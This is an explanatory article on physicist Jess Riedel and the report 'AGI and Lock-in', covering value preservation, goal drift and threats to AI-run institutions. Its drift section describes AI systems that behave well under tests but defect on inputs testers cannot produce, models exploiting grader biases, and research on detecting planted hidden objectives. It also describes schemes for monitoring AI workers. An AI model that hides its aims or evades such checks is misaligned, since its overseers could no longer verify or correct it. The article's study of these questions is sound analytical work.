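# Jess Riedel on AGI and the permanent lock-in of values and institutions

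## Who Jess Riedel is and what the report claims

Jess Riedel is a physicist who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics. He has also written about value lock-in, the possibility that a particular set of values comes to govern civilisation and stays in force for an extremely long time. His writing on the subject contributed to *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report of about forty pages by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman. The three argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve chosen values and institutions for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They discuss only briefly whether people will lock in values and institutions this way, and whether they should.

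### Riedel's career and other work

Riedel studied physics at Princeton and received a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2012, though he did his dissertation research at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He then held postdoctoral posts at IBM Research and at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Ontario. He joined NTT Research, a corporate laboratory for basic science in California, in October 2019, according to NTT Research's *Jess Riedel on Decoherence, Research and Academia*, a 2020 interview. His home page, *C. Jess Riedel*, lists him as a senior research scientist and leader of the foundations and theory group.

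His main subject is decoherence, which explains why experiments can detect an electron in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but nobody detects a chair in one. Air molecules and small vibrations constantly pick up traces of where the chair is, and once the surroundings hold these records, the different possibilities no longer interfere in any way that a feasible measurement could reveal. Physicists picture the wavefunction, the mathematical description of the whole system, as splitting into branches, each of which looks like one ordinary course of events. But as Riedel points out in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025), nobody has a general procedure for finding the branches from the wavefunction of all the atoms alone, without being told which atoms make up a coffee cup. The lock-in argument relies on ordinary digital storage and on judgements about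 AI and power, and uses none of this physics.

Riedel told the NTT interviewer that he looks for very important topics that few others study. He judges his career by its "replaceability", meaning whether someone else would have reached much the same results a couple of years later. He was explaining why he chose decoherence, but lock-in also fits the description.

Some of his other work concerns AI directly. He and eleven co-authors published a benchmark in 2021, listed on NTT Research's profile page *Jess Riedel*, that tests how well language models classify text from a handful of examples. In 2020 he advised Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who was estimating how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) set out the reasoning. By Landauer's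 principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most roughly 10²² bits a second. Riedel was very convinced of this limit. He also thought it reasonable to infer that a computer doing fewer than 10²² operations a second could match the brain's performance, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. He expected the true figure to be far lower, since most of what goes on in a brain is cell maintenance and the like. The lock-in report takes AGI as given, so it does not depend on this estimate.

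*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Riedel as fourth author, comes closer to the report's timescales. It reports a survey of physicists about an event that would end any institution, however stable. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If some region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The team identified 105 suitable researchers and got 20 replies. The average estimate of the chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way was 45.6%, though six respondents answered 50%, often to signal that they had no idea. They were also asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay, if decay is possible at all. Eleven answered 0% and five answered 90% or more. The published average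 for that question, 18.8%, is inconsistent with this breakdown, because five answers of at least 90% alone would bring the mean of twenty to at least 22.5%. The breakdown is the better guide, and it shows that this small group of experts disagreed sharply.

### From the notes to the report

Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* are dated 25 July 2021. He wrote them while working at Open Philanthropy, although by that date he had been at NTT for nearly two years. His home page does not list Open Philanthropy among his former institutions, so it is unclear when he worked there.

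Two days after the date on the notes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). The essay is about computer simulations of particular people, and in it he suggests that a society of them could be extraordinarily stable. Whoever controlled the virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever some chosen thing changed, such as who holds power. In a follow-up, *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky conceded that he had no in-depth technical report to support this and could only link to Riedel's "informal notes". He relied on them in particular for the claim that digital error correction, which uses redundant copies to find and undo any change, could reach "quite extreme levels of stability".

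That point fills about two pages of the joint report, while the question of whether an institution's goals would drift over time fills nine. According to the published statement of contributions, Finnveden was the lead author, and some parts began as an unfinished report that Riedel had prepared as an employee of Open Philanthropy (presumably the notes, or something close to them). Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and both he and Riedel commented on several rounds of drafts. Finnveden did most of the work in the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and had moved to Open Philanthropy by publication. This doesn't show which claims are Riedel's own, so it is safest to credit the report's views to all three.

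The document is dated October 2022. Forethought, the research group that hosts it, lists it under 8 October on its author page *Carl Shulman*. Karnofsky had written in the digital-people essay that he knew of few in-depth analyses of lock-in, and in December 2022 he added a line pointing readers to further analysis.

### The thesis

Finnveden and colleagues begin with five pictures of what might happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years:

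- A: Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life out among the stars and quickly shapes it to reproduce as successfully as possible.
- C: Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one particular higher goal, for instance the greatest happiness of all creatures.
- D: The choices of intelligent beings stay deeply uncertain, and there is never a time when anyone could predict the next thousand years of them.
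- E: People can stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that the long run depends on what happens early on.

The outcome is more or less settled already if the future holds extinction, Darwinian expansion or moral convergence, and it will never be settled if the future is permanently unpredictable. Riedel and his co-authors argue for E, in which some of the most important features of the future are open now but could be settled fairly soon on a scale of trillions of years.

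The alternatives to E are forecasts, whereas E is a claim about what is possible. Stable institutions could be possible even in a world where everybody dies. Riedel and his co-authors think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they accept that someone could reasonably argue that any of the outcomes in A, B or C is probable. The report therefore cannot refute, and is not meant to refute, someone who expects extinction or moral convergence.

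They then break the main claim into three assertions, each conditional on AGI being available:

1. People will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future with no loss of information.
2. With enough investment, they will be able to build institutions out of AGI systems that, with high probability, pursue those values competently and faithfully until something external stops them or the values themselves call for an end.
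3. Such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if most of the world's powers, counted by economic and military weight, agreed to found it and gave it the means to defend itself.

A reader could accept the claim about preserving values but doubt that any institution would stay faithful to them, or grant faithful institutions but doubt that one could defeat every challenger. The condition about the world's powers matters a lot because it extends the claim from well-built machines to the whole of civilisation, and the authors mostly stipulate it.

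The arguments about preserving information and fending off disruption seem "solid" to them. They are less sure that AI systems would adopt the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that lock-in could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve this by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think lock-in for trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, and they regard the arguments as fairly robust support for the weaker claim that the probability of its being feasible is at least 20%.

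### What the authors assume about AGI

They use AGI to mean AI with roughly human abilities. They leave out superintelligence, partly because human-level intelligence is better understood and partly because their argument doesn't seem to need more. They have in mind systems that well-funded people could reasonably be expected to develop if they set out to invest in stability, not just systems that are conceivable. They don't claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing AI with the right stabilising properties might take further work. They also don't think all of the human abilities are strictly necessary, and AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

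For convenience, they mostly write as if future AI will consist of separate agents, somewhat like people, though they grant that much of it could be more like a mapping app. They think this possibility only strengthens their case, because anyone trying to build a stable institution would have more kinds of AI to choose from. That seems right if the builder has no rivals, but any rivals could use the same kinds of AI to try to bring the institution down.

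### What "lock-in" means

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who has the ability to change what. For example, if an AI system could easily rewrite its own goals but was designed never to want to, it is hard to say whether change is impossible. The report is about such systems.

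In their own definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. These probabilities are the estimates of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather and the DNA of people not yet born as random. They are therefore neither a reader's personal hunches nor fully objective facts. This allows statements with two layers, such as "there is a 50% chance that this institution is very stable", where the 50% reflects our ignorance and "very stable" is what the better-informed observer would conclude.

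Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition, and so would many independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently infeasible. Riedel and his co-authors care most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. They count lock-in that isn't permanent if it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is, even if an encounter with aliens ends it after a billion years.

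They admit that their definition treats two very different cases alike. In one, a ruler rashly imposes a personal best guess about how society should look. In the other, a society has reflected on its values for so long that it is now unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. Both count as lock-in because the future has become predictable. Most people would want a word that distinguishes the two, and Ord's definition arguably does, since the reflective society could still change course. The paper's definition is precise, but calling a future "locked in" under it does not imply that the future is good or bad.

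### What the authors do not claim

They do not claim that lock-in is likely, but they offer some reasons to take it seriously. One is that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough period. With a chance of one in ten thousand a year, for example, the odds of avoiding it for 100,000 years are about one in 22,000. The chance could change over time, but they argue that if stable states which now seem fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, that would itself suggest that society had stabilised to some degree.

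They also point out that a dominant group wouldn't need perfect stability at the start. It could secure a few decades of stability and use that time to extend it, deciding along the way what it wanted to preserve. They see getting different powers to agree as the larger obstacle.

They also don't claim that the future is currently highly contingent. Perhaps almost nobody would build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later revise, or most people would reach similar ideas of the good after enough thought. In either case, early choices would matter less than the possibility of lock-in alone suggests.

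However, they do not assume that stability requires much deliberate effort. The world's values might settle by default if all the major technologies had been invented, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could easily give an AI system any goal without making it less capable.

They do not say that lock-in would be good. Locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of what the future might have held. But they would like some things to last, including basic human rights, and they suspect that some stability is needed to prevent bad values from being locked in later. They think an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, is plausibly good. Building one might require some of the same methods as locking in a single creed.

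## How values could be stored and kept from changing

### Minds as records of values

Writing gave people a way to influence distant centuries, but a text contains only what its authors thought to include. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors recorded too little of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about moral dilemmas that new technologies have created. A mind kept in digital form could answer such questions. If whole-brain emulation (digitally copying particular human minds) works, the founders of an institution could leave copies of themselves. If it doesn't, they could train an AI system to serve as the record. It could discuss edge cases with them at length and store a huge amount of data about them, which it could later use to predict their opinions.

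This is why the authors think lock-in could work for nuanced values as well as crude ones. Their examples include making civilisation's decisions democratically and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. They make an exception for values that rule out lock-in or require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long. They also raise a difficulty in their discussion of drift. A copy of a founder, woken after a million years, would need somebody to explain the world to it, and its verdict might depend on the explanation.

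### Error correction

A digital record consists of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a machine can restore a damaged copy exactly. The simplest method is a majority vote. If a computer keeps five copies of a bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value, it loses the bit only if at least three copies flip between resets. The chance of losing the bit falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Other codes need far fewer extra bits. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, implies that a long enough message can be stored or sent with an arbitrarily small chance of error, using extra bits that number only a small constant multiple of the message's length. The theorem doesn't show how to build such codes, but the best modern ones come close to its limit.

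Computation is harder to protect because an error in one step feeds into every later step. Breaking the work into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common result reduces this risk. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic approach in 1952. To keep the overall risk constant in a computation of w steps, the chance of error at each step has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/w. Each additional machine cuts that chance by a constant factor, so the number of machines needs to grow only in proportion to log w, and the total work becomes about w log w instead of w. For 10³⁰ steps, the logarithm to base 2 is only about 100. The vote-counting machinery can also fail, but it can be arranged so that such failures are unlikely to affect much of the hardware at once.

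### How much storage a billion years would take

In October 2022, Finnveden and colleagues posted their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that an error becomes likely over a long enough period, however many copies are kept. He asked how much more storage a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) of data would need for the chance of any error over a billion years to fall below 1%.

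Finnveden assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on a given day, and that the computer takes a majority vote once a day. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

- With one copy, the chance that a given bit never flips is exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or about 0.4%.
- With three copies, a bit is lost if two flip on the same day, which has a daily probability of 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². That makes any one bit very safe, but a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ of them, and a million or two would still go wrong.
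- With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. The daily probability is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, and the whole petabyte survives intact with a probability of about 99.99%.

Accidents such as earthquakes can destroy a whole machine, so he added copies at separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and the institution replaces a lost copy within a day, there is about a 99.96% chance that five sites will never all be down at once in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

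This scheme needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware. Finnveden was less sure about a hard drive left untouched for a billion years, because error correction can't help once the whole drive has lost its magnetism.

The error rate is rough. It comes from an answer in a Stack Overflow thread, *Cosmic rays what is the probability they will affect a program*, which relies on Wikipedia's account of IBM studies from the 1990s. Finnveden thought that better hardware could probably bring it down a lot. But data from working servers point the other way. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, analysed memory errors in a large fleet of machines over two and a half years and found 25,000 to 70,000 per billion device-hours per megabit. That is about 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate. If one puts the top of their range into his formula, and also extends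 the period to a trillion years, the expected numbers of wrong bits in a petabyte are:

| Copies of each bit | Finnveden's rate, billion years | Finnveden's rate, trillion years | Highest measured rate, billion years | Highest measured rate, trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million | 2 billion | over 20 billion | over 20 trillion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | over 100 | over 100,000 |
| 7 | practically 0 | practically 0 | under 0.000001 | under 0.001 |

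Only the first column of results follows Finnveden's calculation, and the others extend it. Five copies are too few at the measured rate, but seven are enough even for a trillion years. Five sites would have about a 30% chance of all failing on the same day at some point in a trillion years, and a sixth site reduces this to about 0.04%. Seven copies at each of six sites require 42 times the original storage, so a period a thousand times longer requires less than twice as much storage.

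All of this depends on errors being independent. The formula multiplies the chance of one flip by itself, which is valid only if one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Schroeder and Pinheiro found strong evidence that most memory errors come from permanent hardware defects rather than random events like cosmic rays. A defective memory module could damage every copy stored on it. An operator could deal with this by keeping the copies on separate modules and replacing any module whose copy repeatedly differs from the majority in the daily vote.

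Faults that all the machines share, such as a flaw in the chip design or a bad software update, are more troublesome. If such a fault can corrupt most of the copies at once, adding more copies of the same kind doesn't help. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the institution would have to keep such faults rarer than one in a hundred billion years. Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware errors are independent, but not that larger events are. They answer that large failures tend to be noticeable and local, so the institution can repair them from copies elsewhere.

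Some hardware failures go unnoticed, though. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes chips that silently give wrong results, usually because of hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions. According to Meta, such errors caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training a Llama language model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that error-correcting codes can miss them. Repeating each calculation on other machines, as Finnveden and his co-authors propose, should catch these errors as long as the machines don't share the defect, so it would be sensible to use several hardware designs.

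Trammell also worried that a civilisation giving 24/25 of its storage to redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals, and that even one without rivals might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this redundancy. He also suspected that random errors would weaken a civilisation much as cancer weakens a body, in which case its rivals would want to prevent them too. He conceded that a civilisation that cared less about the distant future might not find the redundancy worthwhile. Protecting only crucial files seems to resolve the storage problem, but it helps less with computation, because the minds that apply those files to the world would also need reliable hardware.

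### An easier version of alignment

A perfect record of an institution's values has no effect until somebody acts on it. In the report, Riedel and his coauthors give that job to AI systems. They call a system aligned with an institution's goal if it pursues the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and if its failures are accidents rather than attempts to undermine the institution. Accidents should rarely be fatal to an institution with good backups. One exception they mention is a physics experiment that accidentally triggers vacuum decay, which Riedel and others later surveyed physicists about.

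Copies of human brains would preserve human goals in great detail. But humans care about themselves in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict, each wanting its own happiness. Human values also change for many unnecessary reasons. Riedel and his coauthors therefore focus on newly designed AI, which they expect to arrive earlier and to allow more control.

They accept that aligning such systems could be very difficult, but argue that lock-in needs only an easier version. Human-level AI is enough, so nobody has to align anything far more intelligent than people. The systems don't have to share their makers' values exactly. A group might choose a single handover to an AI that mostly shares its values over an endless series of imperfect handovers between human generations. The aligned systems also don't have to compete with unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could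 ban unaligned systems. It could then use very inefficient methods, such as spending years on understanding one system's thinking.

Freedom from competition probably makes the most difference here, but it applies only once an institution is dominant. Before then, its founders would face the ordinary alignment problem while under pressure from rivals and deadlines. Riedel and his coauthors write that if AGI is in wide use before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time left to solve it, and the likely result is a world run by misaligned AI.

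In the forum thread, the philosopher Michael Plant saw a tension between pessimists' claim that AI alignment won't work and the report's warning of lock-in, which assumes that it will. Finnveden replied that the report's claim is about what people could achieve with enough time and effort, and that pessimists tend to agree with it. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. In another reply, Finnveden added that the report offers no new suggestions for solving alignment in a realistic situation with limited time. These replies resolve the tension, but they also mean that the report gives little guidance about whether the people who first build AGI will be able to lock anything in on purpose.

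### Why goals could still drift

According to a catalogue abstract, Riedel's 2021 notes took the existence of stable, goal-directed AGI as a condition. The joint report tries to show that such stability is achievable, but its authors are least certain about this part of their argument.

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from running them correctly. An AI system working in the real world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, some of that learning could alter them. Goals also rely on concepts, so if a system with the goal of protecting people learns of edited or copied minds that fit its concept of a person badly, it is unclear what the goal then requires. A participant in another forum discussion, *The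 control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, accused a fellow commenter of treating error correction as having a "magical quality" that carries over to higher levels of a system. Finnveden and colleagues don't make that mistake, since their argument about drift starts from the fact that error correction doesn't prevent such changes.

Jim Buhler, another commenter, suggested that if an AI's goals were cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking, lock-in would be the default and no special institution would be needed to prevent drift. Finnveden agreed that the discussion of drift would then be mostly irrelevant, since the file of values could simply be stored with enough redundancy. While writing, he had mostly imagined the less convenient case, where goals are not cleanly separated.

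Humans change their values as they age, when they go hungry, under social pressure, and in response to new arguments. Riedel and his coauthors think these tendencies were probably useful to our ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could remove or reduce such tendencies in AI systems. They are not confident that this would prevent drift in every system, so they ask how an institution could remain stable even if some of its members' values changed.

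To keep values from changing, "AGI and Lock-in" relies largely on giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time. When a hard case comes up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently, varying the order of the arguments, and have them compare conclusions. A verdict that depended on the order would be a warning sign. The institution could frequently return ordinary AI workers to a well-tested state, and have less-informed systems supervise those that must keep learning. The supervisors would need a very high bar for raising the alarm, because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

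Supervision would include tests, but the authors say a disloyal system could behave well until it met something that testers cannot produce but it can recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. They therefore propose extra supervision whenever something so unusual appears, and transparency tools to examine the system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

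Current methods are a long way from this. Researchers test them by training a hidden objective into a model and checking whether a method can find it. Asking the model is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a secret goal, falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) used a model that Anthropic had created for such tests, which exploits biases in how it is graded. The model detected none of this cheating when it reviewed its own answers. Researchers then trained a second, "honest" persona with access to the same internal states, and that persona detected the cheating and identified the particular bias.

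*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) went further and suppressed three planted objectives in each of two models, including an objective to advertise a made-up dessert. Suppressing them could make the models' answers generic, and the researchers present the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished remedy.

These results are encouraging, but they concern objectives that somebody planted and knew to look for. Lock-in would require confidence about systems whose objectives nobody knows in advance. To have a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal failure for a million years, an institution would have to keep its yearly risk to about one in a hundred million. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer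 2025 models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The comparison is loose, because an institution with fresh copies and supervisors could recover from many individual failures. Still, the case for near-perfect verification depends on what future tools might achieve.

Repeatedly resetting a human mind, or putting it through some of these tests, would be seriously wrong, and AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning their interests matter in their own right. The authors admit that such an institution could be a moral catastrophe. They think it may be possible to design AGI that this treatment doesn't harm, but they leave the question open, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do.

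### Flawed arguments and the price of avoiding them

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a more fundamental difficulty on the forum. In Dai's example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The argument exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new design produces something else.

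Copies of a mind can share a flaw, just as computers can share a hardware fault. Majority votes remove random mistakes, but a thousand copies with the same blind spot will mostly vote the same way. Briefing the copies differently would help only if some of the briefings exposed the flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed. He said that if a civilisation wants to keep thinking about its values, it remains an open question how reliable its thinking will be, though his best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming at the truth would succeed. Alternatively, a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems sticking narrowly to their jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling philosophy. He said this seemed like a bad idea.

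Riedel asked whether Dai meant to question the desirability of lock-in rather than its feasibility, because it seems hard to combine lock-in with enough flexibility for unforeseen philosophical arguments. Dai answered that if the only workable method destroyed 99% of the universe's potential value, that would be more important to know than that a method exists. He then softened the criticism, since he already thought lock-in was clearly feasible if extreme losses of value were accepted, and others might not. He also doubted that a civilisation could stop philosophy while continuing with technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

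The report answers that doubt only briefly, saying that purely technological progress seems unlikely to cause drift. An institution that disagreed could also stop technological progress, but depending on when it did so, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Dai's objection therefore weakens the claim about trillions of years more than the claim about millions.

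The authors note that preventing philosophical reflection could also keep a set of values stable even if careful reflection would show it to be incoherent. They concede that institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up acting in much the same way, whatever values they started with. This might happen if there are objective moral truths that enough reflection would uncover. It might also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent in a vast universe has reason to take account of the values of distant agents who think as it does, because its own choices are evidence about theirs.

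If so, Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about stabilising many different sets of values would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions. They hope that few would refuse. The most important decision for the founders of a dominant institution would then be whether to let it keep pursuing those questions.

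## What could bring down an institution run by AGI

### Why earlier regimes fell

An institution that kept its values intact could still lose a war or fall to a coup. Finnveden and colleagues discuss how earlier regimes ended through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favoured new values, and rebellion from within.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 and kept most foreigners out for much of that time. But Japan fell behind in military technology and had to open its ports after American warships arrived in 1853. Domestic opponents later overthrew the shogunate. In the Soviet Union, a lot depended on who was in charge. The government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Communist rule ended in 1991 after Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reform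 it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the economics website Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states last only if committed successors take over. But while freer countries exist, he wrote, a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which tends to weaken their commitment, or fall dangerously behind. In a 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan said the Soviet system's real weakness was that the people at the top lost faith in it. He thought totalitarian rule over the whole Earth might last 1,000 or even 10,000 years, since nobody could compare it with anything better.

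An institution run by AGI would not need successors for its leaders, because AI systems don't age. AI soldiers and officials that shared its goals would have no reason to rebel. The institution could study the likely effects of a new technology before allowing it, or stop developing new technology altogether. But AGI alone would not prevent foreign intervention, because foreign powers could have AGI too.

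### Would it matter if dictators didn't age?

Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if Stalin's research programme to make himself immortal had worked. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought ageing mattered much less. He used databases of political leaders to model how age affects the risk of losing power. In an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*), he estimated that without ageing, authoritarian leaders' average time in power would rise by only four years, from roughly 12 to 16.

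According to Sandberg, a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling quickly. The risk drops as he gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most fall to the ambitious people around them.

When the interviewer raised this finding with Caplan, he replied that fully totalitarian rulers are different. He said that of the four regimes he had named, only Pol Pot's in Cambodia ended before its leader died, and that Pol Pot had no nuclear weapons to deter the Vietnamese invasion. But four regimes are too few to support a figure like 80%, and one of them, Hitler's, outlived him by only a few days because it was losing a war.

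Both could still be right, since Sandberg's estimate is an average and lock-in would need only one exceptional ruler. He would have to be very exceptional, though, because a ruler with an average reign of 16 years who faced the same risk every year would have less than a one in 10²⁷ chance of lasting 1,000 years. Sandberg's explanation also suggests that immortality wouldn't help much if the ruler still had to rely on people who wanted his job, so loyal AI staff probably matter more for lock-in than longer lives.

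According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup considers three explanations, and only one is medical advances, so the trend doesn't settle the disagreement.

### The dominant institution

Finnveden and colleagues argue that what they call a dominant institution could stop any other group from becoming strong enough to threaten it. Such an institution has military and economic power that nobody can contest, its AI agents are stably aligned with its goals, and it is determined to keep its position.

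Much of the conclusion follows from assuming that the institution starts out dominant. By definition, no foreign power could then defeat it. It would also have none of the rivals that, in Caplan's account, make elites lose faith, and it wouldn't need to adopt risky technologies just to keep up. If the institution weren't dominant, AGI would still solve the problem of ageing and perhaps disloyal staff, but two states run by AGI could destroy each other.

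Becoming dominant might be hard. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* roughly estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next hundred years or so at below 1%. It gives a dictator who tries to entrench his rule permanently, when the technology allows it, a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world is expected to resist. It also quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. These figures concern dictators, and a coalition of major powers might meet less resistance. But Finnveden and his co-authors start from a point where any resistance has already failed or never arose.

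Once dominant, the institution wouldn't depend on human supporters. Even brutal rulers have needed people to fight for them, run their offices and grow their food, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because troops refused to storm the parliament building. AI systems could do all of these jobs, so a general strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten the institution.

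The institution could therefore leave people free to do many things, but it would have to keep them from acquiring weapons that could defeat it. It would also have to control who left for space, since a group that got far enough away could build up its strength out of reach. It might have to restrict ideas too, in case an argument turned its own AI systems against its values. Human dissent alone would do little harm to an institution that needed no human help.

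An institution that banned revolution could still let people vote on laws, leaders and even its own goals. It could have its AI systems carry out the results, and use force only against anyone who tried to take power in some other way. Constitutions already attempt something similar. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. But a constitution works only as long as enough people are willing to enforce it, whereas aligned AI systems could enforce the ban on revolution even if most people had turned against it. The founders would decide whether voters could repeal the ban.

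### The cost of watching everyone

To enforce its bans, the institution would have to know if anyone was secretly building a weapon or planning an escape. AI systems could do the watching, but this would have been unaffordable at 2022 prices. Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of roughly as much computing power as a human brain at about $10 an hour. At that price, giving each of 8 billion people a round-the-clock AI watcher would cost about $700 trillion a year. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.

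Computing has become cheaper since then. In 2025, cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100 chip for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match a brain. If one chip per watcher is enough, surveillance would cost $140 trillion to $210 trillion a year, which is still more than the world produces. To bring that down to 1% of current output, the rental price would have to fall below two cents an hour.

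However, the institution wouldn't need one full-time watcher per person. Simple programs could screen most of what people do and pass only the suspicious parts on to the watchers. With one watcher for every 100 people, the cost at $2.50 an hour would be under $2 trillion a year, less than the world spends on its armed forces. An economy run by AGI would probably also be much larger than today's.

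An institution run by AGI might have to monitor more AI systems than people. If a monitor uses no more computing power than the system it watches, then assigning one to every AI worker would at most double the computing power required, however many workers there were. An institution without competitors could probably spare the extra computing power, but one that still had rivals would be using up to half of its total on monitoring.

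### Hacking

Riedel and his coauthors' main doubt about whether a dominant institution could defend itself is about cybersecurity. An institution that controls every army and factory isn't safe if a small group can take over the computers that run them. Redundant storage wouldn't help much, since a hacked machine can store and carry out the attacker's instructions perfectly.

The institution would have some advantages over today's computer users. It could decide who had powerful computers, keep its most important systems off any network, and spend decades checking a small amount of simple software. It could also run several independently written versions, so that no single flaw affected them all. But over millions of years, a single successful attack might be enough to bring it down. The institution would be safest if it could find every serious flaw in its core software and then stop changing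 that software, but this would be difficult if it kept developing new technology.

### Natural disasters

Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that natural events, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require a risk about 100 times lower than Ord's estimate, and a 99% chance of surviving a trillion years would require one about 100 million times lower. The claim by Riedel and his co-authors therefore depends on a civilisation run by AGI being much sturdier than ours.

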